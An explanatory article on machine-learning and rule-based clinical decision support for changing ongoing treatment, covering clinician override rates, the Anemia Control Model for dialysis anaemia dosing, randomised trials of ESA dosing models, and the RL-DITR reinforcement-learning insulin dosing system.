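# Changing ongoing treatment on machine-learning advice from patient records, and when clinicians should override it

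## How a patient's record becomes a proposed change in treatment

An electronic medical record (EMR) is the digital file in which a hospital or clinic keeps a patient's diagnoses, test results, drugs, vital signs and notes. Clinical decision support is software that reads this file and produces information to help a clinician decide, such as a warning, a probability or a dose. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, mostly rules written by people that check a new prescription against a list of known dangers. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program uses past records to determine how data relate to output. Much of this software helps clinicians find disease, while a smaller part proposes changes to treatment that a patient is already receiving.

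A recommendation is a specific action that the software proposes. An alert is a message that appears when a value or predicted risk crosses a set threshold. A clinician overrides a recommendation by rejecting or changing it, and overrides an alert by dismissing it.

### One patient, from record to order and back

The path from record to proposed change is easiest to follow in a system whose designers counted the steps. In *Clinical Decision Support for Hypertension Management in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Samal, Kilgallon and colleagues (2024) tested an alert in 15 primary care practices in Boston for patients with kidney disease whose blood pressure stayed too high. The alert runs on rules, and a learned model would replace the calculation in the middle but leave the rest of the path mostly unchanged.

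For example, a 75-year-old woman might take 5 mg a day of lisinopril, a drug that lowers blood pressure and protects the kidneys. Two blood tests at least 90 days apart have shown reduced kidney function. Her systolic pressure (the upper number) was above 140 at an earlier visit and is high again today. When her doctor opens the chart, the software checks these values, finds that her lisinopril dose is below the 40 mg ceiling, and selects the next dose up. A window then blocks the screen. It shows the readings that triggered it and two orders with their boxes already ticked, one for lisinopril 10 mg and one for a blood test in one week, because the drug can raise potassium and strain the kidneys. The doctor must accept the orders, defer them to the next visit, or override them and give a reason.

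Accepting the proposed change puts the orders in a basket, where the doctor signs, holds or cancels them. Treatment changes only if she signs and the patient collects and takes the new tablets. Next week's potassium result and next month's blood pressure reading go into the record, and the software reads them the next time somebody opens the chart.

Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed 1,243 of these alerts in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*. Clinicians overrode 59.6% and deferred another 14.6%. Of the orders that reached the basket, they signed 33% of first prescriptions for lisinopril's drug class and 12% of dose changes. The most common reasons for overriding were plans to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. One clinician typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". This comment seems to express reluctance to settle a dose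 in the first minute of a visit more than disagreement with the advice.

In the randomised trial, blood pressure fell by an average of 14.6 mm Hg after 180 days in patients whose doctors saw the alert, and by 11.7 mm Hg in patients for whom the alert ran silently in the background. The gain was modest, and the share of patients who got below 140/90 did not differ reliably between the groups. In the alert group, 49.9% of patients received an action in line with the recommendation, against 34.6% in the other group, so doctors probably wrote many of those orders outside the alert window. Anyone judging the system by its acceptance rate, the share of recommendations carried out as given, would have missed its effect on blood pressure.

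Errors in the record can also affect later advice. In four cases, a doctor apparently signed a drug order by mistake, and the error was discovered when the patient got in touch. One patient had found losartan, a drug she had never taken, on her visit summary. Until her doctor removed it, any software reading her medication list would have counted her as taking the drug.

Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, a theoretical paper from a company that works with such software, write one turn of the loop as a record:

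*I* = (*s*, *r*, *δ*, *a*, *k*, *c*, *o*)

Here *s* is the patient's recorded state, *r* the recommendation, *δ* the clinician's response (accept, modify or reject) and *a* the action taken. The clinician is *k*, the payment and organisational setting is *c*, and *o* is the outcome measured later, for instance blood pressure at 30 days. Because *s* includes only what someone entered, a patient who has stopped her tablets without telling anyone looks like one whose tablets do not work. The outcome *o* results from *a*, so when the clinician rejects the advice, nobody observes what would have happened under *r*.

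### What the model computes

Patient records are hard to calculate with because nurses may take a heart rate every few hours but a blood sample only once a day, and some tests are never ordered. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) describes models that used about 50 kinds of measurement from ward patients who were getting worse. The simpler models used the latest value of each measurement and summaries of the previous 24 hours, such as the minimum, maximum and rate of change. For a neural network that reads sequences, the researchers divided time into steps of two, four or six hours and carried the last value forward. If a patient had no value for a measurement, most of the models used the median from the training patients. A missing test can therefore look the same as an ordinary result in the data, though some versions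 also marked filled-in values.

Choosing what the models should learn to predict was harder. If the researchers had used the treatments doctors gave, the models would have learned to copy existing practice, including its delays and mistakes. So physicians read the charts of 3,995 hospital stays that an earlier program had flagged as high-risk, confirmed real deterioration in 2,480, and noted which treatments would count as lifesaving. They could use notes written after the event. The researchers also kept past treatments out of the inputs, partly to prevent current habits from influencing the predictions. This kind of chart review is slow and expensive, and few training sets include it.

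### Four kinds of output

The least directive output is a risk score, a predicted probability of an event. eCART, the program that flagged the ward patients, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death. When the score is high, the clinician still has to work out whether the danger is real, what is causing it and what to do. Pulick and colleagues' models are more directive. They estimate the probability that a patient needs each of ten treatments, including antibiotics, fluids and steroids, but don't specify dose or timing.

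A dose forecast predicts what a patient's next blood test will show if they receive a given dose of a drug. The software makes this prediction for several doses and proposes one whose predicted result falls within the target range. The clinician has to judge whether that target suits the patient, and whether something outside the data, such as a recent bleed or missed doses, explains the latest results. The clinician can later compare the forecast with the next test result to see how far off it was.

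A learned treatment rule goes directly from the patient's state to a proposed action. Developers usually build these rules by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns how to choose a sequence of actions from the rewards that follow them. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues trained on intensive care records to recommend treatment for sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to infection. The developers set the goal of treatment when they define the reward. The clinician can then accept or refuse the proposed action, but often has little except her own judgment to check it against.

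Written advice from a large language model is the newest and least uniform kind. The model reads the notes and returns text that may flag a possible misdiagnosis, point out a missing test or suggest a different drug. The clinician must pick out the sentences that call for action, check them against the record, and turn them into an order with a dose.

Clinicians spend time checking, acknowledging and documenting the advice even when the right course was already clear. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, calls this "verification work". If clinicians must give a written reason only when they disagree, following the advice becomes easier than overriding it, even when the advice is poor.

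### Why a treatment under way is different

At first diagnosis, a patient has not yet been treated for the condition, but later records also reflect the effects of treatment. A systolic blood pressure of 150 on 5 mg of lisinopril means something different from 150 on no drug. Past records are also distorted because doctors treat sicker patients differently, a problem called confounding by indication.

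Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Out of 100 severe and 100 mild cases, doctors give the drug to 80 of the severe and 20 of the mild. Of the 100 treated patients, 25 die, compared with 16 of the 100 untreated. A program that compared only these totals would advise against the drug, even though it helps both groups. Adjusting for severity corrects this error if the record includes severity, while assigning the drug at random avoids it even if the record does not.

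The decision also recurs, and by then the clinician has seen how the patient did on the drug. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such a painkiller before. They overrode 37 of the remaining 949 alerts, or about 4%.

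But a patient's past tolerance of a drug can mislead. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) reviewed overrides of warnings about drugs and doses unsuited to patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers found 35.8% of overrides justified for renewed prescriptions and 4.7% for new ones, so experience with the patient did help justify some overrides. But they accepted only 32% of the 180 overrides that prescribers explained by saying the patient had tolerated the drug. They wanted evidence such as stable kidney function over the previous six months, and often could not find it.

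Changing treatment has its own dangers. Van der Sijs points out in *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009) that cancelling an order can itself be the medication error, and some software does not check for the interactions that matter when a drug is stopped. Rule-based software can also mishandle a switch between drugs. At the university hospital in Leuven, Belgium, the software looked for clashing drugs within seven days either side of each prescription, so a doctor who replaced one blood thinner with another got a "very severe" warning even though the patient was not going to take both. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022), Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues traced half of 38,409 such alerts to pairs of blood thinners. Yet when pharmacists checked 8,159 overrides of these warnings, they found 88 in which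 both drugs were still running.

### Judging the advice

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that an alert catches. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true cases. If 50 of 1,000 ward patients deteriorate, and an alert fires for 40 of them and for 95 of the others, its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 30% (40 of 135). On a healthier ward, where only 10 in 1,000 deteriorate, the same error rates give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones. The predictive value drops to 7% only because fewer patients deteriorate.

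A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the event. Papers more often report the AUROC, which measures how well a model separates patients who have the event from those who do not, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A model can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated. If a well-calibrated model's probabilities were all halved, the ranking of patients would stay the same, but a threshold of 20% would select only those whose real risk is 40% or more.

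Neither measure shows whether patients benefit. Testing that requires using the system in practice and comparing outcomes with and without it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched for such studies in general adult medicine up to May 2026 and found nine, six of them randomised.

Some trials of dosing software are non-inferiority trials, which test only whether the software is no worse, by more than a fixed margin, than the staff who normally set the dose. For example, usual care might keep 60% of patients in the target range and the software 58%, with a margin of 10 percentage points. If the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −7 to +3, the trial has shown non-inferiority. If it runs from −13 to +9, the trial has not, though the observed difference is the same two points. A wide margin makes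 non-inferiority easy to show, so the margin is worth checking before the result.

### What two decades of drug alerts show about overriding

Machine-learning advice appears on screens where clinicians have been dismissing rule-based warnings for years. In 2003, doctors told Heleen van der Sijs, who led the electronic prescribing project at Erasmus University Medical Center in the Netherlands, that they often confirmed orders without reading the alerts. The literature review that followed, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reported a range of 46.2% to 96.2% across 23 studies. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many useless ones.

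Override rates don't show whether the software or the doctors were at fault, because they count right and wrong overrides alike. Two studies covered primary care practices tied to the same pair of Harvard teaching hospitals from 2009 to 2011. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that prescribers overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate. Cho and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 78.2% of the kidney alerts, and that only 29.4% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. Both samples leaned towards frequent overriders, so neither appropriateness rate describes the average doctor. But these rates differed far more between the studies than the override rates did.

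Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, judged the alert and the response separately, for 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department:

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert not relevant | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of these alerts and responded appropriately to 92.4%. But only 28 alerts were relevant, and doctors wrongly dismissed 15 of them. They also followed eight alerts that they should have ignored. The exact counts are uncertain because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that doctors often override, and their reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant and less on whether the responses were appropriate.

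Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study in which actual or potential drug harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones.

The override rate depends on how overrides are counted. An earlier study of the Seoul system used only computer logs and put the rate at 61.9%. The later figure was higher partly because chart review showed that many doctors had deleted the order when the alert appeared, then entered the same one again within 48 hours. The choice of alerts and a change of drug database also raised it. The rate depends at least as much on how alerts are designed. In the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system intercepted 96.9% of prescriptions that set off a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a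 reminder. A hospital could therefore lower its override rate by relabelling its reminders as mandatory, even if the alerts became no more accurate.

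## Monthly anaemia drug doses in dialysis

Healthy kidneys release erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. Failing kidneys release too little of it, so most patients on haemodialysis, in which a machine filters their blood about three times a week, become anaemic. Anaemia means having too little haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen. Doctors treat it with iron and with erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs), drugs that act like erythropoietin, and review the doses after each blood test, usually every month.

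Most clinics aim for a haemoglobin between 10 and 12 grams per decilitre. Patients below that range tire easily and may need transfusions. Randomised trials have shown that raising haemoglobin to the level of a healthy person can do harm, according to *Anemia of chronic kidney disease* (2016), a review in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*. Gandjour, Apel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management* that using erythropoiesis-stimulating agents (ESAs) to reach higher levels increases the risk of stroke, heart attack, heart failure and death.

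The target haemoglobin range is hard to hit because the drug acts slowly. A new red cell takes about 13 days to develop in the marrow and then survives for 60 to 90 days in a patient with kidney failure, so today's haemoglobin reflects doses given over the past three months. A doctor who raises the dose after a low result, and raises it again a month later because little has changed, may find the patient's haemoglobin well above 12 g/dL by the third month. Cutting the dose in response can then make it fall too low. Responses also vary between patients, and in the same patient over time, because inflammation, bleeding and lack of iron weaken the drug's effect.

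### How the Anemia Control Model picks a dose

Fresenius Medical Care, a German company, built the Anemia Control Model to guide anaemia drug dosing in dialysis, and it also runs the clinics where researchers have studied the model. The software forecasts haemoglobin and then searches for a dose.

Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues (2016) describe the forecasting step in *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin*. They used the records of 1,558 patients in Portugal to train a small neural network, a program with many adjustable weights tuned on past examples. Its inputs from the previous 90 days include drug doses, iron stores, a marker of inflammation and measures of how well dialysis is working. It also takes in the doses of iron and of darbepoetin, a long-acting ESA, planned for the next 90 days. The network then predicts the change in haemoglobin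 after three months.

The software makes this forecast for several planned doses and gives each one a score. If *d* is a dose and *H*(*d*) the haemoglobin forecast under it, the software proposes the dose that maximises

*U*(*H*(*d*), *d*)

where *U* rewards a forecast close to the target and penalises heavy use of the drug. For example, a patient might have a haemoglobin of 10.3 on 30 micrograms (µg) of darbepoetin a month. If the forecasts are 9.8 for 20 µg, 10.4 for 30 µg, 10.9 for 40 µg and 11.8 for 60 µg, the software would probably propose 40 µg, because its target is centred on 11.

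The doctor then accepts or rejects the proposal. In the Spanish clinics described below, a doctor who rejected it had to write a different prescription and choose a reason from a list. The software makes no proposal for some patients, including those who have recently had a transfusion or missed many dialysis sessions.

Barbieri and colleagues tested the forecast on 12,467 haemoglobin measurements. It missed by 0.75 g/dL on average, and a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than 1.06. The target range is 10 to 12 g/dL, so even a dose aimed exactly at 11 would leave roughly a quarter of patients outside the range three months later if nobody adjusted it in between. The errors were also largest for patients with the lowest and highest haemoglobin, where accuracy matters most. On average, the forecast was about 1 g/dL too high for the quarter of patients who ended up lowest, and too low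 by almost as much for the quarter who ended up highest.

About 11% of the test forecasts were off by more than 1.5 g/dL. Hospital stays, transfusions and problems during dialysis, such as bleeding or infection, accounted for at most 449 of these errors (about a third), so most had no recorded cause that a doctor could have spotted.

Confounding by indication also makes it harder to use such a forecast to compare doses. Doctors had given high doses mostly to patients who responded poorly, so the network can learn to underestimate the effect of a high dose. The test shows how accurately the network predicts haemoglobin at the doses doctors chose, but it is weaker evidence of the network's accuracy at doses they would have avoided.

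### Results before and after the software arrived

The best-known study of the software in use, *An international observational study suggests that artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2016), followed 752 patients in three countries and compared a year of ordinary care with a year in which doctors saw the software's suggestions. The share of haemoglobin results on target rose from 70.6% to 76.6%, and the median darbepoetin dose fell from 0.63 to 0.46 µg per kilogram of body weight a month. Where doctors followed the suggestions, 83.2% of results were on target.

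The first comparison is weak because the study had no control group, and anything else that changed between the two years could have contributed to the result. But it does include results from patients whose doctors refused the advice. The 83.2% figure leaves them out and can be badly misleading.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients are stable and 20 are hard to treat because of infections or bleeding. The software has no effect, so 90% of the stable patients and 40% of the hard-to-treat patients end up on target whether or not doctors follow its advice. Doctors accept the advice for most of the stable patients but override it for half of the hard-to-treat ones.

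| | Advice accepted | Advice overridden | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, on target | 63 of 70 | 9 of 10 | 72 of 80 |
| Hard to treat, on target | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 8 of 20 |
| Total on target | 67 of 80 (84%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

The share of patients on target is 19 percentage points higher when the advice was accepted than when it was overridden, even though the software had no effect. A gap would remain even if the advice were harmful. If following it lowered every patient's chance of being on target by five percentage points, 79% of the accepted group would still be on target, compared with 65% of the overridden group. Studies of sepsis alerts have the same problem when they compare patients whose doctors responded with patients whose doctors did not.

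### What happened when doctors stopped overriding

Real figures from two Spanish clinics look much like the invented ones. Bucalo, Barbieri and colleagues (2018), in *El modelo de control de anemia*, followed about 215 patients through six months with the software, six months without it and six months with it again. These are the results for the first phase:

| | Accepted | Rejected | No suggestion |
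|---|---|---|---|
| Haemoglobin results | 697 | 180 | 239 |
| On target | 85.4% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| Above target | 4.6% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| Below target | 10.0% | 14.4% | 23.0% |
| Median monthly darbepoetin | 10 µg | 60 µg | 30 µg |

The sixfold difference in dose suggests that doctors were overriding the software in patients who needed far more of the drug. But the doctors chose the doses in the rejected group, where nearly 18% of results were above target, so they may have given too much in some cases. The table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

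Patients who receive dialysis through a catheter can be harder to treat because they tend to respond worse to ESAs than those with a fistula, a surgically made connection between an artery and a vein. Doctors rejected about a fifth of suggestions in both groups, and in each group accepted advice had better results than rejected advice. Catheter use therefore doesn't account for the gap in results, though other differences between patients still could.

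The second phase with the software is more informative because doctors had almost stopped overriding by then. They accepted 950 of 958 suggestions (99%), compared with 79% in the first phase. The share on target rose from about 82% to 86%, counting accepted and rejected suggestions together to remove the selection problem. It should have fallen if the earlier overrides had protected difficult patients. Fewer patients had catheters by the second phase, which may explain part of the rise, but the rise is still some evidence that many of the early overrides had done no good.

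Bucalo and colleagues mainly compared phases with and without the software. Of all results, 78.2% were on target in the first phase with the software, 72.7% in the phase without it and 80.9% when it returned. A result that worsens when a tool is withdrawn and recovers when it comes back is more persuasive than a single before-and-after difference. But both phases with the software ran from May to October, and the phase without it ran from November to April. Infections are more common in winter and make ESAs less effective. Patients spent more days in hospital during the phase without the software, and their levels of an inflammation marker were higher than in the phase that followed. The season may therefore explain some of the difference.

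The benefit also seems to have been limited to patients who were easier to treat. Among those with a fistula, the share on target went from 83% to 73% and then to 84%. Among those with catheters, it rose from 65% to 71% and stayed there, with no sign that the software improved it.

### Comparisons with other clinics

A dosing tool adds less where doctors already dose well. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Guide Medication Dosage* (2023), Garbelli, Bellocchio and colleagues, all employees of the company, compared treatment guided by the software with care in clinics that did not use it. They grouped those clinics by the share of patients who had previously been on target, and matched patients on their characteristics. Haemoglobin was on target 18% more often with the software than in clinics where fewer than 70% of patients had been on target, 8% more often than in clinics at 70%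 to 80%, and 1% more often than in clinics above 80%.

The evidence for a saving in drugs was stronger. Even compared with patients at the best clinics, those treated with the software were a third less likely to receive an ESA when their haemoglobin was already above 12, which counted as inappropriate use. This benefit seems believable, because a busy doctor can easily miss when a drug should be stopped, and software can easily check for that.

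Patients care more about staying well than about a laboratory range, and a later study looked at hospital admissions. *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024) matched about 1,950 patients treated according to the software with the same number from clinics without it. The software group had 74.3 admissions per 100 patient-years, compared with 86.7 in the other group. Survival did not differ significantly over a year of follow-up.

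The selection problem returns here in a less visible form. The software group contained only patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the suggestions, while the comparison group had no such filter. Matching was supposed to make up for this, but large differences remained:

| After matching | Software group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis through a fistula | 78% | 66% |
| Online haemodiafiltration | 75% | 20% |
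| Mean age | 67.6 years | 63.3 years |
| Diabetes with organ damage | 31.5% | 27.3% |

Online haemodiafiltration is a form of dialysis that removes more of the larger waste molecules, and some earlier studies linked it to fewer admissions. The researchers could not adjust for it because the clinics that had the software were largely the ones that used this treatment. Fistulas also cause fewer complications than catheters. The software group was older and had more diabetes, which should have raised its admissions, so not all the bias favours the software. But the imbalances could still produce a difference as small as 12 admissions per 100 patient-years. The study could have compared every patient in the clinics that had the software, including those whose doctors refused its advice, with every patient elsewhere. That would have avoided selecting patients by whether their doctors accepted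 the advice, but it would not have removed the differences between clinics.

Gandjour and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, then treated the admissions difference as an effect of the software that lasts for the rest of a patient's life. Adding savings on drugs, they valued the software at €38,423 per patient to German health insurers. The calculation assumes that the software caused the difference, which no randomised trial of the Anemia Control Model has established.

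### A randomised trial of four models

The randomised trials of other dosing software are small. In a 2010 trial by Brier and colleagues, 60 patients received doses set by either a predictive program or a standard protocol. Yang, Shu and colleagues (2023) report in *Physician Compliance With a Computerized Clinical Decision Support System for Anemia Management* that haemoglobin fluctuated less with the program, but about as many patients were on target, and patients dosed by the program received more of the drug (129,300 units compared with 97,600). Such software evidently does not always reduce drug use.

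*Computer-assisted prescription of erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in patients undergoing maintenance hemodialysis* (Lim, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial at a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The researchers randomly assigned 124 patients to have either doctors or machine-learning models set their ESA doses about every two weeks for six months. Neither patients nor treating staff were supposed to know which group a patient was in.

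The researchers tried four models one after another, each for three rounds of dosing. The first averaged many decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and adjusted for each patient's usual response. The second was similar but more elaborate. The third and fourth were neural networks that processed a patient's records in sequence. Before they were used for dosing, all four models had predicted haemoglobin in past records with an average error below 0.5 g/dL.

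The main test was whether a model could keep haemoglobin as close to 11 g/dL as doctors did, within a margin of 0.25 g/dL. A second test was whether it kept as many patients between 10 and 12 g/dL, within a margin of 15 percentage points. The first and simplest model passed both tests, and the others passed neither. Over the whole trial, 69.7% of patients in the software group were on target, compared with 73.5% in the doctors' group. The second margin is generous, because a model that keeps just over 60% of patients in range could count as no worse than doctors who keep 75% in range.

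The ranking of the four models is uncertain because each was used for only six or seven weeks, and red cells last longer than that. When the first model was introduced, patients' haemoglobin still partly reflected doses their doctors had prescribed before the trial. Doses given under each model then affected results under the next, although Lim and colleagues assumed they did not. The simplest model may well be the best, but showing this would take a trial that assigned different patients to different models.

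Local rules allowed at most two syringes a week. Doctors often chose a dose between none and the maximum, but the neural networks rarely did. In the last round, the software gave 48 of 50 patients either no drug or the full four syringes over two weeks, while doctors did so for 28 of 54.

The researchers traced this to the design. The models predicted haemoglobin from the dose, and nothing in them discouraged a sudden jump from zero to the maximum, which doctors avoid because guidelines tell them to adjust gradually. Extreme doses were also common in the training records. The measure used to select the models, average prediction error, gave errors within the safe range the same weight as errors that would take a patient out of it. A model could therefore score well and still recommend dosing that few kidney specialists would choose.

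### The second doctor and the stopping rule

Lim and colleagues added two safeguards because nobody knew beforehand how the models would behave. A second doctor, who did not know whether a dose came from a colleague or a model, reviewed every prescription. If she thought a dose could push haemoglobin below 9 or above 13, she replaced it, which counted as a failure. The trial would stop if failures exceeded 5% in any one round or in total.

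The second doctor replaced 16 of 1,348 prescriptions, about 1.2%. Eleven of these came from the models and five from doctors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models' failures were split almost evenly between doses that were too high and too low. Serious adverse events were similar in the two groups, with one death and five patients needing transfusions in each, but a trial of this size could detect only a very large difference.

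Hiding the source of each dose was a good choice, because a reviewer who knew that a dose came from software might have trusted it too much or too little. She also reviewed the doctors' prescriptions, so the trial shows how often ordinary care produces a dose that a colleague would stop. The trial cannot show how much harm the review prevented, because both groups had it. The threshold was also wide, and the reviewer let through many of the extreme doses, presumably because a single fortnight without the drug, or at the maximum dose, would seldom take a patient outside 9 to 13.

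### More agreement, fewer patients on target

Experience at Far Eastern Memorial Hospital, near Taipei, is a reason not to conclude from the Spanish clinics that hospitals should simply persuade doctors to accept more advice. In 2019 the Taiwanese hospital's dialysis centre introduced software that recommends ESA and iron doses from rules written by kidney specialists, with no machine learning. It did not interrupt doctors' work, and nobody rewarded or punished them for following it.

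Yang, Shu and colleagues compared records from 2016 to 2018 with those from 2020, covering 717 patients and 36,091 haemoglobin results:

| | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's dose agreed with the software | 56.2% | 78.6% |
| Haemoglobin on target (10 to 12) | 61.3% | 56.2% |
| Haemoglobin above 12 | 21.5% | 29.0% |
| Haemoglobin below 10 | 17.2% | 14.8% |
| Doctor changed the dose | 15.5% | 31.7% |

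Before the software existed, 56.2% of prescriptions already agreed with what it would have advised. The researchers calculated this by running the old records through the new rules, and counted a prescription as agreeing if it went in the same direction as the advice and differed from it by less than 50%. An acceptance rate of 79% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because the software can have changed at most a minority of those decisions. Few studies of acceptance rates report this baseline.

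Agreement rose, but control of haemoglobin got worse by the usual measure. Fewer patients had severe anaemia and more had haemoglobin that was too high, as if the whole distribution had moved upwards. Whether this was worse overall depends on how a doctor weighs the symptoms of anaemia against the risk of a stroke.

The study also can't show that the software caused the change, because it had no control group and patients had higher iron stores in 2020 than before. Yang, Shu and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the software made low haemoglobin results less common because doctors followed its advice. They based this on the odds of a low result, which were 16% lower after the software arrived but only 3% lower, and no longer distinguishable from no change, once they adjusted for doctors' agreement with the software.

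That argument has two problems. Software and doctor are most likely to agree when a patient is stable and neither wants to change much, so agreement may partly reflect easier patients. Also, the same adjustment barely affected the drop in on-target results, where the odds were 29% lower before it and 27% lower after it. Even if compliance explains the good results, it explains little of this drop, and the study offers no other explanation. The safest conclusion is that a hospital can achieve much closer agreement with its software without bringing more patients into range.

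### Why kidney specialists accept or refuse

In 2022, three years after the software arrived, one of the hospital's senior kidney specialists interviewed all 17 of her colleagues about it. Yang, Cheng and Kuo (2025), in *Qualitative study on physicians' acceptance of a clinical decision support system*, report that all 17 found the software helpful and easy to use, and 14 thought it saved time. But they estimated that doctors adopted only five to nine of every ten recommendations. The doctors may have been kinder about the software because a colleague was asking, which makes their objections more interesting.

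Sixteen of the 17 described limits in the rules. Ten said the software considered too few facts about the individual patient, ten said it could not deal with unexpected circumstances, and seven said it looked back over too short a period. The last complaint fits the biology, because the software used changes over the previous two weeks to adjust a drug whose effects last for months. Doctors also had to consider insurance rules, cost and the patient's wishes, none of which the software's rules covered.

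The doctors' reasons for accepting advice often had less to do with its quality. One junior doctor described accepting the dose and skipping the calculation "if I feel like my judgment aligns closely with the recommended dosage". This is sensible, but it means that easy cases end up in the accepted group. Some doctors admitted that when they were busy they adopted a dose without looking at the patient's data again. Doctors may therefore have accepted a recommendation with or without checking the dose.

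Twelve of the 17 doctors worried that doctors would become dependent on the software, especially those still learning to adjust the drug themselves. Twelve also said it should never issue prescriptions on its own, however strong the evidence, because the doctor remains responsible. The other five could imagine it replacing their judgment in particular circumstances. All 17 wanted solid evidence that it worked before relying on it. The hospital's own results, which appeared the following year, would have given them little reassurance.

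Some doctors also said that they might not adjust a drug if the software made no recommendation. This could be a serious problem with a tool like the Anemia Control Model, which made no suggestion for about a fifth of the haemoglobin results in Bucalo and colleagues' study. Those results came from patients who were new to the clinic, had recently had a transfusion or had missed sessions, and only 59% to 65% of the results were on target. A doctor who assumed that the dose was fine because the tool made no suggestion would neglect the patients who most need attention.

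## Daily insulin doses in hospital

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's tissues. In type 2 diabetes the body responds poorly to insulin and gradually makes less of it, so many patients eventually need injections. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages vessels and nerves over the years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, seizures or unconsciousness within hours. Illness, hospital meals and other drugs all change how much insulin a patient needs, so hospital doctors often review the dose every day.

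Insulin dosing suits software better than anaemia dosing does, mainly because the results arrive sooner. Mealtime insulin works over a few hours and long-acting insulin over about a day, whereas an anaemia drug affects haemoglobin for months. Nurses in the studies below measured glucose four to seven times a day, so a poor dose usually showed up by the next day's ward round. The target is also easy to measure. A common one is a glucose level of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L (70 to 180 mg/dL), and researchers report the share of the day a patient spends in that range as "time in range". Doctors also know roughly which doses are plausible, so developers can rule out extreme ones.

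The same speed makes mistakes dangerous, because an overdose at bedtime can do harm before anyone reviews it. *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 British audit in which about 18% of hospital patients with diabetes had at least one episode of hypoglycaemia.

### How RL-DITR learns to dose

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error, which would be unacceptable when giving insulin to real patients. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this by first building a simulated patient. Their system, RL-DITR, learned from the records of 12,981 patients at two Shanghai hospitals, covering 119,941 days of treatment.

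The researchers divided each day into seven periods around meals and bedtime. A neural network condenses a patient's history (glucose readings, insulin doses, blood tests, symptoms in the notes) into a state *s*. The patient model then takes the state and a dose *a*, and predicts the next state and a reward *r*:

(*s*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₜ) = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Another part of the network converts each state into a predicted glucose reading, and seven steps simulate a day. The dosing rule is a separate network that outputs a dose between 1 and 40 units for each state. During training, the patient model predicts what follows each dose, and the rule then outputs the next one. Training favours doses that lead to a higher total reward. Each step's reward is weighted 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, so a reading a full day ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one.

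The reward depends only on glucose. The published formula appears to misplace a bracket, but in its standard form, with glucose *b* in mg/dL, it is

*r*(*b*) = −1 if *b* < 70, and otherwise

*r*(*b*) = 1 − min{15.5, 10 × [1.509 × ((ln *b*)^1.084 − 5.381)]²} / 7.75

The reward is highest, at 1, when glucose is about 6.2 mmol/L. It is 0 at 10.0 and −1 from about 12.2 upwards. It also drops from 0 to −1 as glucose falls below 3.9, which trains the rule to avoid lows. But a reading of 3.8 and a life-threatening 1.5 both score −1, so the reward does not train the rule to avoid the more dangerous reading more strongly.

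RL-DITR's reward also favours tighter glucose control than guidelines recommend for most hospital patients. Aberer and colleagues note that the recommended range is 7.8 to 10.0 mmol/L, because aiming lower causes more hypoglycaemia. As glucose rises across that range, the reward falls from about 0.8 to 0. Tighter control may be reasonable for people admitted specifically to get their diabetes under control, as the patients in the training records were, but it would be harder to defend for a frail patient with pneumonia.

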